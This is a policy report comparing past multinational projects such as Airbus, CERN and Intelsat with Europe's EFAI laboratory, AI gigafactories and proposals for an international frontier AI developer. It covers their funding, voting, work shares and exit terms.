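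These rules cover what CERN buys. They don't divide the design of the accelerator, which CERN's own staff control.

### What the successes had in common

Airbus, MBDA and CERN each had someone in charge of the whole product, a test of success that their governments could not easily relax, and lasting funding. The table compares them with three projects that did worse.

| Project | Who put the whole together | Who judged the result | How states committed money | What states gave up |
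|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | A consortium with one manager, then one company | Airlines that could buy Boeing | Loans for each model | Control of design and sales |
| MBDA | One company | Armed forces and export customers | Mostly national orders | Some national skills, by treaty |
| CERN | Permanent staff at one site | Physicists, through published experiments | Yearly contributions that members owe by treaty | The veto on most decisions |
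| Concorde | French and British firms jointly | Airlines, almost all of which refused it | A treaty with no right to cancel | The right to leave |
| A400M | One company, with an engine that governments favoured | The governments whose factories built it | A fixed price, which they later raised | Very little |
| FCAS fighter | Dassault, but Airbus disputed its powers | The same governments | One phase at a time | Very little |

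Concorde suggests that committed money is dangerous without the other two conditions. Neither government could stop, so both kept paying for an aircraft that only their national airlines put into service. The A400M had a single contractor, but its buyers were also protecting their own factories. Ariane and the F-16 fit the pattern too, since each had a clear leader, outside customers and a government committed to paying for much of the work.

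MBDA fits least well. Its main customers are its home governments, which sometimes protect it. But 43 per cent of its sales in 2015 went to countries where it had no sites, and there it had to compete with American companies.

These conditions are easier to recognise afterwards than to use for forecasting, because the cases became famous by succeeding. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee success. In the early 1970s Dassault led the development of a small airliner, the Mercure, with firms from several other countries and a French government loan. The project had a strong leader, money and customers who were free to choose, but Dassault sold only ten aircraft, all to one French domestic airline.

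Only CERN required states to pool sovereignty, and it pooled decisions about an activity with no weapons, exports or trade secrets. Airbus required governments to lend money and then let companies decide. This also required concessions. Airbus grew for a decade without a British owner, and Germany had to accept final assembly of the first models in France. MBDA needed something in between. Its governments kept their vetoes but promised in writing to depend on each other, 14 years after the companies had merged.

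## Europe's publicly funded frontier AI programmes

The seven governments that launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in December 2026 plan to lend it time on public supercomputers, whereas CERN's members pay in cash. Private companies have promised most of EFAI's cash so far. EFAI will also have to share Europe's researchers and chips with several other EU and national programmes.

### What the founders announced

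Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded EFAI with the European Commission. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes EFAI as a non-profit laboratory based on open science. The laboratory will take on projects that pay off too slowly for venture capital and need more computing power and engineering than a university has.

Companies have pledged €800 million over five years. They include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The founders say EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. If that is all cash, at least €200 million must come from elsewhere.

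The governments plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, running continuously. At an assumed rent of €2 per GPU hour, this would be worth €200 million a year, compared with €160 million a year from the companies. The governments' contribution may therefore be larger, but it is less firm, since the companies have made a commitment and the governments are only "planning" to give access.

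According to Telecompaper, the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member of the laboratory's advisory committee.

EFAI's founders want to go beyond large language models, the kind of system behind most chatbots. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the early priorities:

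- reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error
- agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision
- physical AI, for robots and other machines
- world models, which predict how an environment will change

Open publication will make it easier for seven governments to share the results, because none of them can lock the others out. It also lets American and Chinese companies use whatever EFAI discovers, so Europe would gain the ability to run and change the models itself, but not an exclusive lead. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), takes a more guarded approach and recommends using the laboratory for security-sensitive research, including work with military uses, and protecting it against espionage. A laboratory can publish some projects and protect others, but the founders will need to decide who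 makes that choice.

### From "frontier" to "future"

France, Germany and the Commission announced the project in November 2025 as the European Frontier AI Initiative. According to CFG, they promised the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world". They also planned to hand over successful projects once private investors were ready to pay for them.

The promise to be the best funded was less ambitious than it sounds, because few non-profits train large models. The Allen Institute for AI, probably the best known in the United States, received $152 million in 2025 from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia for a five-year project. EFAI's private pledges alone are more than five times that amount.

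By January 2026, 30 leading researchers backed the plan, according to an internal document described in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The launch, then due in late March, took place eight months later, with five more governments and a new name.

It is unclear how much the change from "frontier" to "future" means. The first announcement referred to models that would "push the frontiers of AI", whereas the launch text emphasises long-term research and new companies. This could be a retreat from competing directly with American laboratories, or a sensible choice, since a latecomer with less money has a better chance with methods the leaders have neglected. Telecompaper still describes a laboratory for frontier models.

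The delay also reduced what the money can buy. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate it grows about 2.3-fold in eight months, so a budget that covered one such model in March would have covered less than half of one in December. This matters less if EFAI doesn't try to match the largest models.

### Who will decide

The founders are setting up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for digital projects run by at least three member states. The Élysée reports that the Commission will speed up approval. Until the consortium exists, it has no legal seat, no director and no binding voting rules. The founders may have privately agreed on some of these.

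The 2022 law settles some of the questions in advance. An assembly of members takes the main decisions, and a director runs the consortium. A government can join by contributing something other than money, which suits those offering computer time. Companies may join too, but governments must hold a majority of the votes, even if they provide little of the cash. The Commission attends without a vote but can veto decisions about spending from EU programmes that it manages centrally.

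The law lets the governments choose their own voting rules. They could give each member one vote and decide by majority, as CERN does, or require unanimity. They could also weight votes by contribution, which would give a country with a large supercomputer more influence over the research. CFG advises against consensus, citing earlier European ventures as warnings.

Control also depends heavily on whether the consortium is the whole laboratory or only the governments' side of it. If the companies' money goes to a separate foundation, governments might control the machines but not the research. If everything goes through the consortium, the companies would provide most of the cash but have a minority of the votes.

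Other EU members can join an EDIC later on fair terms. Spain would be an obvious candidate, because it hosts one of the EU's largest supercomputers, in Barcelona. CFG also wanted partners from Britain, Canada and Switzerland, which are outside the EU and so have no such right.

### Prizes, subsidies and a virtual institute

Most of the other programmes avoid a joint laboratory and give money or computer time to teams that already exist.

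The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a competition for teams that want to build a large open model. The prize is mainly time on the EU's supercomputers. The winner is called EUROPA, which was also the name of the rocket that failed in the 1960s. The competition avoids the rocket's main problem because one team wins the whole job and no country has a claim to part of it. The losing teams' countries still help pay for the work through the EU budget.

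Germany runs its own competition, Next Frontier AI, through SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation. SPRIND has €125 million for the competition, eliminates some teams at each stage, and hopes to end with up to three new laboratories. Even if three teams shared all the money from the start, each would get only about €42 million, so private investors would have to pay for any large model. SPRIND can decide quickly because it answers to one government. Its competitions are generally open to teams from other European countries, which is unusual for a national programme.

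The industrial project, IPCEI-AI, works almost the other way round. EU law normally limits the subsidies governments can give companies, but it makes an exception for an "important project of common European interest", or IPCEI, which several governments plan together. Each government selects and pays companies in its own country, and the Commission checks whether the subsidies are justified. In December 2023, for example, the Commission let seven governments spend up to €1.2 billion on cloud computing.

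Under this arrangement, each government spends its money only in its own country, so every country gets back exactly what it pays. ESA needs quarterly calculations and corrections to come close to this. But nobody is responsible for the programme as a whole. A government with a large budget can support many companies, while one with a small budget may support one or two, whether or not they are the best in Europe.

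The Commission is also funding a research network, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) reports that a group called the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence won the competition to run RAISE's pilot, a "virtual institute" with centres in 17 countries. The head of IDEAS, the only Polish partner, also advises EFAI, so the two projects may coordinate, but they will be looking for many of the same researchers.

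Governments have also continued to make their own deals. Six weeks before the EFAI launch, Germany announced an agreement with Nvidia to bring more Nvidia chips to the country. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, wrote that the investment was reportedly in the hundreds of millions of euros. They thought the agreement sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. France and Germany similarly kept buying national and American fighters while they worked on a joint one. Chips are easier to share than fighters, though, and Germany could use some of the Nvidia chips to meet its promise to EFAI.

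### The gigafactories

The largest sums are for buildings and chips. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) proposed "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission first wanted up to five for €20 billion. It asked for expressions of interest and received 76 proposals from 16 countries.

It opened the formal bidding on 30 July 2026. By then, 18 member states supported the plan for up to seven sites costing more than €30 billion in total, Loupia (2026) reports in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*. Split evenly across seven sites, €30 billion would be about €4.3 billion each.

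Most of that money has not been committed yet. Loupia puts the EU's contribution at €5 billion, about a sixth of the total. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, Stan (2026) found only about €1 billion committed. The larger figure may include money from future budgets. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* adds that France planned to contribute €100 million. Private investors will have to provide most of the rest, and they will want the gigafactories to have customers.

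EuroHPC, the body through which the Commission and member states buy supercomputers together, runs the selection. It can choose at most seven sites, and 18 governments back the plan, so at least 11 of them will host no site unless some sites span several countries. Governments without a site would need a promise of computing time to justify paying. EuroHPC already has a system for sharing time on its supercomputers. The EU pays part of the cost of each machine and receives a matching share of its time, which EuroHPC awards to researchers from any participating country. The host and its partners keep the rest.

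| Programme | Money or compute | Main payers | Who chooses | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | €800 million over five years, plus a planned 100 million GPU hours a year | Companies in cash, governments in computer time | An assembly with a majority of government votes, if the laboratory is an EDIC | Seven founding states; others can join |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Time on EU supercomputers | EU | The Commission, through a competition | One winner, EUROPA |
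| Next Frontier AI | €125 million | Germany | SPRIND | Up to three laboratories at the end |
| Gigafactories | More than €30 billion hoped for | Mostly private investors | EuroHPC | Up to seven sites |
| IPCEI-AI | Set by each government | Governments, each for its own companies | Each government, with Commission approval | Companies that governments nominate |

### How far the money goes

The governments' 100 million GPU hours are a lot by the standards of European public research. Axner (2026) counted 30,324 GPUs in EuroHPC's supercomputers in January 2026, with another 27,104 on the way. If all of these GPUs ran constantly, they would provide about 500 million GPU hours a year, and EFAI would need a fifth of that. From 2021 to January 2026, EuroHPC awarded time to 2,334 projects. If EFAI's hours come from the same machines, other researchers will have to wait longer or use less computing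 time.

The amount of work done in an hour also varies by chip. Some of EuroHPC's chips are designs from 2020 and 2021, which are much slower than current ones. Newer machines will help, and Rißka reports in *LUMI AI Factory* that a €388 million EuroHPC system in Finland should start in 2027 with AMD's latest chips. The system is AMD's second large European order, which gives AMD a commercial reason to support EFAI. A single large training run also needs its chips in one place, so 11,400 chips are less useful spread over several countries than in one building.

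Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open model of 2024, and EFAI could repeat that three times a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using only 2.8 million GPU hours for the final training run of its V3 model later that year. These figures leave out most of the failed experiments and smaller tests, which can use more computing time than the final run. Still, EFAI's allowance looks sufficient to test new methods at a large scale.

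EFAI's cash and computer time together come to roughly €360 million a year at the assumed rent, or about $390 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. That is about one thirteenth of the $5 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimated OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024. OpenAI's spending has grown steeply since, so the gap in 2026 is much wider.

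CFG cites an Epoch forecast that only organisations with budgets in the billions will be able to train frontier models from 2027, the year EFAI should start. EFAI will have a little over a third of a billion euros a year. On that budget it can't keep up with the largest models by copying the American companies. It might still find a cheaper method, as DeepSeek partly did, or produce research that a richer European company then develops.

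EFAI's backers are spending far more elsewhere. Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AMD bet $8.2 billion on the company of Fei-Fei Li, an American computer scientist who builds AI-generated virtual worlds. That is more than nine times what all of EFAI's private partners have pledged over five years. Schwarz has announced an €11 billion data centre in eastern Germany. Hürriyet Daily News reports that at the Paris summit where the founders launched EFAI, 80 companies presented about 30 other projects worth more than €3 billion, and the French company Mistral AI and the Dutch manufacturer ASML agreed to build computing capacity for advanced models.

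The companies expect profits from their own projects and cannot expect them from a non-profit that publishes its results, so these comparisons don't show that they doubt EFAI. Both the companies and the governments could raise their contributions considerably if the first years went well. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would supply EFAI's yearly compute allowance in about six weeks.

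## Proposals for an international frontier AI developer

EFAI expects to have roughly €360 million a year in cash and computer time. Researchers and think tanks have proposed much larger international developers of frontier AI. The two proposals with full budgets would spend about 30 and 320 times as much a year as EFAI. Under some proposals, middle powers would build frontier models without the United States, while under others the United States would lead the project and its allies would share the cost.

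### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In *The Moonshot*, an essay from the days after the withdrawal, Leicht (2026) writes that the government was worried about cybersecurity at home and hardly considered its allies. He concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI, because Washington may cut off access for domestic reasons that foreigners can do little about.

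Before June 2026 this danger was mostly hypothetical. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) warned that a country with frontier AI could threaten to restrict or cut off other countries' access. The group of 29, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that without multinational development, middle powers must choose between dependency and weakness. A country that runs its tax office and hospitals on foreign models gives the supplier power over it, but avoiding those models means falling behind countries that use them.

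### Sharing the cost of training

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, by the same group, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, while the cost of printing rises with the number of readers. Countries could therefore share the cost of training and then each run the finished model on their own computers.

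Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion. Seven governments that split such a cluster equally would each pay about $3 billion. This is a minimum, because a developer also needs staff, electricity and many smaller experiments. The projections also assume that past trends will continue.

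The group also points out that 87 of the world's 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who have already moved to American companies, so a joint project might try to recruit any of them but could not count on all of them joining.

### A company or a laboratory

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint company to develop frontier AI. It argues that publicly funded research groups are badly suited to the task because they pursue many separate research agendas and produce models that hardly anyone uses. Each country would choose a national organisation, such as the French company Mistral or Spain's supercomputing centre in Barcelona. Together these organisations would carry out pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, and sell a single product. Each would then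 adapt the model to its country's language and run it in local data centres, much as national airlines fly jointly built Airbus aircraft.

They would start with four laboratories. A first test could involve only two laboratories and ten people, using about $150,000 of computing over three months. The company would at first sell existing open models instead of spending $2 billion on a new one, so that it had customers before taking on large costs. Governments could buy shares, promise to use the models in public services, and provide data and computer time.

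Finding customers would be hard. By the proposal's own figures, ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots in mid-2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent even in France. The proposal also concedes that the comparison with Airbus is weakest here. A few dozen airlines bought most airliners, and governments influenced many of them, whereas AI companies sell to millions of people who can switch in a minute.

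They suggest that a national organisation could operate as a public utility. A regulator would let it earn a fixed return on its computers and data if it offered everyone affordable access. This would give it a steady income, but they admit that guaranteed profits might weaken its incentive to innovate. The arrangement would also weaken the customer pressure that helped Airbus.

CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025, proposes a public laboratory that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. About €25 billion of this would pay for data centres. The EU, member governments and some companies would commit most of the money in advance. A board of government representatives would set the strategy, and companies would only advise. The design borrows at least as much from ARPA, the American defence research agency, as from CERN. Programme directors would choose their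 own partners and run projects for five to seven years.

Universities and companies across Europe would do the laboratory's open research, while a permanent team at a secure site would handle sensitive work and the largest models. This would give many countries a share of the work without breaking up the central team. CFG warns that governments with much influence over the funding of individual programmes might favour their own industries.

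The laboratory would restrict access to its models as they became more capable. At first it would publish them for anyone to use. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the laboratory would license it only to approved companies. It would run the most dangerous models itself and sell access to them.

### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht thinks a project on the scale of EFAI is useless for sovereignty. He lists the frontier AI initiative among good ideas that the European Commission has watered down, and he proposes spending $500 billion over four years.

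| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying roughly half of the coalition's existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing capacity | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
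| Total | $486–511 billion |

He says his figures for chips and data centres might be off by a lot but should be the right order of magnitude. He budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but even at the higher salary they would cost only $4.8 billion over four years. The mistake hardly affects the total, which depends mostly on the price of chips. The $80 billion, which Leicht calls "effectively a package of bribes", would pay for lower energy bills, support for people who lose out from AI, and money for regions that host data centres.

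The founding coalition would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would welcome Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts that they can be relied on to join, because they depend on the United States for security. Washington could also offer a wavering member large data centres and exemption from export controls in return for leaving. The coalition would set up a company with highly paid founders and full control of the technical work. The company would absorb firms such as Mistral without keeping their management, since Leicht thinks top researchers regard these firms as failed competitors.

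Each government would appoint a "czar", a minister or senior official with a team of AI policy specialists. The czars would explain the project to their governments, warn the company when it was about to cross a political red line, and warn governments when they were slowing the work down. They would not help run the project. In the quarrel over the joint fighter, each government mostly sided with its own company, and a czar would face similar pressure to defend a site in their own country if the project wanted to close it.

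Leicht also wants to make leaving expensive. Governments would own shares in the company and lose them if they left early. He says the public likewise owned shares in Airbus, although Airbus's home governments financed development mainly through loans.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government has promised $50 billion and paid $20 billion. If it could leave and keep 40 per cent of its shares, it would stay only if it expected the full holding to be worth more than $50 billion. If leaving meant losing everything, it would stay as long as it expected the full holding to be worth more than the $30 billion it still had to pay. The penalty would therefore keep governments in the project if it was doing moderately well. It would have little effect at the start, when governments had few shares to lose, or if they expected the project to fail. Leicht also suggests making members irreversibly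 commit most of their money, staff and computers in advance.

### Protecting the project from American pressure

The project would need chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government could block their export. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to respond by withholding supplies American companies need, such as raw materials and the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. If East Asian countries joined, the coalition could also withhold memory chips. Nvidia cannot make its products without such supplies, so it would have a strong reason to lobby the US government to allow the exports.

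Leicht calls this a highly risky bet because the coalition would use most of its bargaining power to protect the project instead of securing access to American models. He also thinks the American government would probably tolerate the project only as long as it did not expect the project to succeed. The coalition's leaders would therefore have to persuade their own taxpayers that the project would work without persuading Washington, even though both would see the same news coverage.

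### A plan or an argument against one

Leicht says that some people will read his essay as a plan and others as a reductio ad absurdum, which shows that an idea is hopeless by following it to its conclusion. He thinks the second group is more likely to be right. After describing leaders having to ask their cabinets for $500 billion, he writes, "In the real world, none of this will happen." He expects governments to keep managing their dependence by making access deals, attracting American investment and becoming good at using AI.

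Leicht's argument depends on his claim that a cheaper project would not solve the problem. A common suggestion is a fast-follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht replies that if the United States withholds its best models, a follower will have nothing to copy and will fall further behind, and that if it doesn't, countries are better off buying them.

The June withdrawal doesn't fit either case neatly. The models were unavailable for 19 days, during which a government with a slightly older model of its own could have kept important services running. Leicht concedes that a fast-follower gives countries secure access where they don't need the very best model. But such an interruption is a weak argument for a new multinational developer, because governments can already download open models and run them on their own computers.

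Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about partial success. They think even a project that fell short of the frontier would bring researchers home, produce valuable data and give governments people who understand AI. They agree with Leicht that only competitive models would end the dependence, so their case for a smaller project is based on its industrial benefits. Governments might get many of those benefits more cheaply through a competition such as Germany's.

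### How Intelsat tied votes to use

Supporters of an American-led project have a different precedent in the international satellite organisation Intelsat. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why the US government brought in other countries. It wanted a quick victory in the space race with the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. It also needed other governments' consent, because each country had to have a ground station.

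In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to develop a satellite system with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, which owned the satellites while COMSAT managed them.

Members invested in Intelsat and voted according to how much they were likely to use it, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. A country with 5 per cent of the traffic would have about 5 per cent of the investment, votes and returns. It would also pay for the calls it made. Countries therefore didn't need to bargain over how much each should pay, and the largest users had the most influence.

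The arrangement favoured the United States, which started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, partly because the formula counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii. The rules limited the votes of countries that joined later, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

Fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members, so the United States needed some European support. On the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent. The European members could delay these decisions for two months but could not stop them if those three countries sided with the Americans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

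Intelsat's founders were also cautious about work shares. Members' firms received contracts in proportion to investment only if their price and quality were competitive, whereas ESA guarantees each country a minimum return.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and the system covered every continent by 1969. The United States had obtained favourable initial terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. New agreements that took effect in 1973 limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system, and began moving management away from COMSAT. Fibre-optic cables and regional satellites later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

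Forethought argues that allies would have more bargaining power in an AI project than they had in Intelsat, since the United States depends on them more for AI than it did for satellites. But the United States had a reason to include them in Intelsat that is largely missing for AI. An international satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so every new member made the system more useful to the others. An American company can sell access to a model in Germany without the German government owning any of it.

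### Designs led by the United States

In 2023 the researchers Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. MAGIC would have been the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, which would have required a global ban on all other such projects.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something less drastic. The United States, its democratic allies and the main AI and chip companies would build models together. They would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips to avoid having to outbid companies for those already on order. If it worked, they would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. Private developers could continue, but the project would get the best chips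 first, and eventually perhaps all of them.

Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 programme. Washington would again take the final decisions, and allies and companies would advise without formal votes. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security services. Allies would use the models online or through licensed operators in their own countries. They could leave if they disagreed, and Belfield thinks this would make Washington careful. The threat of leaving is weak if a departing ally has to leave behind the computers it helped to buy. Washington could also remove a partner, as it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme.

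Belfield compares this project with private companies and a purely American government project. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, and last for feasibility.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the allies more power. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. The list leaves out France, the home of Mistral and a founder of most of Europe's large joint projects. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and outsiders who did the same would receive cheap access and some of the shares.

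Shares would determine votes:

- The United States would own 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them.
- Countries that had agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10 per cent.
- Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block these alone, but so could any four founders together.

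If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and nobody voted with those shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. That is just over two thirds, so only the other founders' right to refuse would limit its control.

Forethought adds physical protection against a member that ignores the rules. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could shut them down. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the weights unless six founders agreed. These safeguards might let the allies stop an American government from taking over the project, something COMSAT's partners could hardly have done. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

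Belfield and Forethought both think allies could get better terms by threatening to build frontier AI without the United States. A middle-power project might therefore be useful even if nobody completed it. But Washington would have to believe the threat, and Leicht's budget gives Washington good reason to doubt it.

### Work shares, votes and exits

| Proposal | Members | Who pays | Who decides | Who gets the model | Main precedents |
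|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Canada, Germany, Japan and other middle powers | Governments, through shares, purchases and computer time | The company's managers, under a structure still to be chosen | National organisations, which adapt it and run it | Airbus |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers, with no fixed list | Governments, in money, computers, data or staff | Appointed leaders under government oversight | The founders would settle this | CERN, Airbus, Intelsat |
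| CFG | EU and associated countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | The EU, governments and companies | A government board on strategy, staff on the rest | Everyone at first, then fewer users as risks grow | CERN, ARPA |
| Leicht | The EU, Canada and Australia at first | Mostly governments, in return for shares | The company's founders, with advice from czars | Coalition governments and companies first | Airbus |
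| Belfield | The United States, allies and companies | Governments and companies | The American government | Member countries, under American security rules | F-35 |
| Forethought | Nine founders, with others joining later | Members, in proportion to their shares | The United States on most matters | Founders jointly control the weights | Intelsat |

None of the proposals includes strict geographical return, though most would spread some of the work across countries. Tan and colleagues reject permanent national quotas and would let each laboratory's role change as its skills developed, whereas Airbus's partners kept their specialisms. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer main sites than member states, so some members would have none. Leicht would choose data centre sites mainly by speed and available electricity, then add a few to satisfy treasuries that want investment at home. He doesn't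 say how many he would add, or who could refuse a treasury's request for one.

The proposals are less clear about voting. Forethought has the most precise rules, and Belfield rejects formal votes for allies. CFG would require a supermajority for strategic decisions but leaves the founders to negotiate its size. Leicht would give full members voting rights but doesn't say what they would vote on or how many votes each would have. Abecassis and colleagues want "agile" governance and set no voting rule, to avoid pre-empting the founders' choices. Tan and colleagues also leave the rule open, because they haven't decided whether the company should be a merger, a cooperative or a looser federation.

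Leaving the voting rule open is understandable in a proposal meant to attract governments, because each would find something to object to in a fixed rule. But "agile" could describe either a director who answers to one annual meeting or a committee in which every minister has a veto.

The proposals give even less attention to how a member would leave. Abecassis and colleagues set no terms for it. Tan and colleagues plan for closing the whole company if it fails to grow, but not for one country leaving. CFG cites CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years, and would let its proposed laboratory expel a member that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the laboratory's work.

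Leicht has given the most thought to how to keep members in, but he doesn't say whether a country that lost its shares could keep using the models. A government that already had a copy of the weights could keep running the model after it left, even if it stopped paying for the next one, whereas a government that leaves a fighter programme before production has no aircraft to take with it.

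## What the record predicts about dividing work and control in a joint AI lab

Only some of the reasons joint weapons projects ran into trouble apply to a laboratory like EFAI. In some ways a model should be easier to share than a fighter jet, because every partner can have a complete copy and none needs a version that can land on an aircraft carrier.

### Splitting a training run

Partners in a joint fighter program can each build a separate part, such as a wing or a tail, but partners in an AI lab can't divide a model this way. During training, thousands of chips each process some of the data, calculate how to adjust the model, and combine their adjustments before the next step. One team has to choose the data, the model's structure and the settings, because a change to any of these affects the whole model.

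Partners can still divide the chips, although distant data centres can't exchange adjustments to the model fast enough to combine them at every step. Google DeepMind's method, DiLoCo, avoids this problem by giving each site a full copy of the model. Each site trains its copy separately for many steps, then sends only the total change. A central program merges the changes and sends back the result.

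*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google has used the newest version to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, about what existing connections between data centres can provide. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for models trained conventionally.

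That is good evidence for small models, but Meta's largest model of 2024 had 405 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) also tested the method with up to 2.4 million chips, but only in simulation. The real runs used thousands. Some companies have trained larger models across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives Google's first Gemini model as an example, though Google has not made clear how many sites it used or how far apart they were. In November 2026, *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) still described one data centre as the normal place to train a large model.

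Companies spread training over several sites mainly because one site can't get enough electricity. The largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Even so, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. EFAI has no such shortage. Its promised computing time equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, which would draw roughly 17 megawatts if each chip and its cooling needed 1.5 kilowatts. One building could hold all the chips. If EFAI trains in several countries, it will be because several governments have machines to offer.

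### Claims for a return

Governments divided the work on fighters because they were paying for them and wanted jobs at home in exchange. The governments behind a joint AI laboratory have the same motive. They can't easily claim a piece of the training run, so they will probably claim things around it that can be divided, such as data centres, offices, data work and spin-off companies.

Some of these claims have already appeared. The gigafactory plan has 18 supporting governments and at most seven sites. The Élysée lists new European start-ups among EFAI's aims, and each founder will presumably want some of them. Germany has also obtained promises from Cohere, a Canadian AI company that is taking over its German competitor Aleph Alpha. Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, reports that Cohere has committed to secure jobs, research and investment in Germany, and that the federal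 government plans to buy a stake with special rights for one euro.

These claims should do less damage than work shares did on the Eurofighter, because the laboratory could meet some of them with little waste. Polish speakers are well placed to check Polish training data, and a data centre in Finland might have cheaper electricity than one in Germany. Dividing research between national offices would probably do more damage. If seven governments each insisted on a research team, the laboratory could have the same problem as Airbus during the A380 project, when engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse could not combine their designs.

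EFAI will probably have more sites than its director would choose, since demands for a national return arose even at CERN, which has no commercial product. How much this will slow the research is much less certain. The prediction about sites would be wrong if, by the end of 2029, the laboratory did most of its work at one or two sites and the governments without a site were still contributing.

Giving members access instead of contracts could reduce these claims. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and receive licences and access in proportion. European countries already share American transport aircraft and EuroHPC's supercomputers in this way. But these precedents involve finished machines, and CERN's members still track their industrial returns even though their physicists can use the collider.

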